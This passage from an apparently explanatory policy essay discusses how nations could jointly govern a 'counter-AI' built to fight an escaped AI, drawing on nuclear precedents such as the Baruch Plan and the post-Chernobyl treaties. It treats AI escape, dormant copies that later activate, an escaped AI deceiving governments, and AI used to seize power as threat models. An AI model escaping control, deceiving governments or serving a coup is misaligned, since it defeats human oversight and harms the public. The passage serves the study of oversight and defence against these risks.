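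Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a few people could use advanced AI to seize power if they had exclusive access to it or if the AI was loyal to them. An emergency project would create exclusive access on purpose. A head of state might use the counter-AI against political opponents at home, and foreign partners might not notice or might not want to stop it. The project could reduce this danger by keeping tamper-resistant records in several countries, requiring staff from at least two members to approve each use, and training the counter-AI to refuse tasks outside its mandate. Staff would also need a protected way to report misuse to other members.

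Countries have tried before to give up a decisive weapon, but they failed because they could not agree on the order of the steps. In June 1946, the United States proposed that an international authority take over all dangerous atomic activities. Under the Baruch Plan, named after the financier Bernard Baruch, the United States would give up its bombs only after inspections and punishments were in place, and no country could veto the punishments. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks failed.

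A counter-AI coalition could avoid repeating this by agreeing on disposal before anyone had the system. The members could require the project to keep the weights only on machines that several of them guarded, and to destroy the weights when its authority ended. Nobody would then have the system, but the world would have no defense if a dormant copy of the escaped AI became active. Keeping a sealed copy under a shared key would preserve that defense, but members would still be tempted to take the system for themselves. In both cases, the engineers would remember how they built it, so the members would also need to agree on terms for sharing knowledge, which the Quebec Agreement had left vague.

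### Agreements made before a crisis

Most proposals to ease the conflict between speed and consent involve obtaining consent early. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the United States and China should start talking regularly before a crisis makes it necessary.

Nuclear safety provides a useful model. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on April 26, 1986, and the Soviet government admitted it only two days later, after Swedish monitors had detected radiation. By September, governments had adopted two treaties. One requires states to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. The other covers emergency assistance and lets states list in advance the experts and equipment they could send. Under it, the country that asks for help directs the work on its own territory.

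The US-China channel resembles the first treaty, but no AI agreement yet resembles the second. An AI equivalent of the second could let each government run the counter-AI on its own networks, using a shared system that other members had tested. That would avoid many of the disputes about sovereignty and necessity, but it would not help with a country that refused to join or whose government the escaped AI had already deceived.

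Members could settle the practical details in the same agreement. They could name the officials who answer alerts at night, reserve compute in several countries and sign contracts with developers for unfiltered models. National legislatures could pass any missing emergency powers in advance. Regular exercises would show whether the arrangement worked, ideally with Chinese and American officials playing their own roles.

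Preparing in advance has drawbacks. Developers might take more risks if they expected governments to deal with an escaped AI. A standing team with legal authority to enter computers worldwide would be an attractive target for spies and politicians, and a false alarm could trigger its deployment. AI models chosen in advance would become outdated within months. To hide details of the plan from an escaped AI, member governments would also have to hide them from their own voters.

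Under an agreement, governments could limit these dangers by preparing the people, permissions and computers without keeping a finished counter-AI ready. This would save the months they might otherwise spend negotiating, but the builders would still have to make the counter-AI and find out whether they could trust it.
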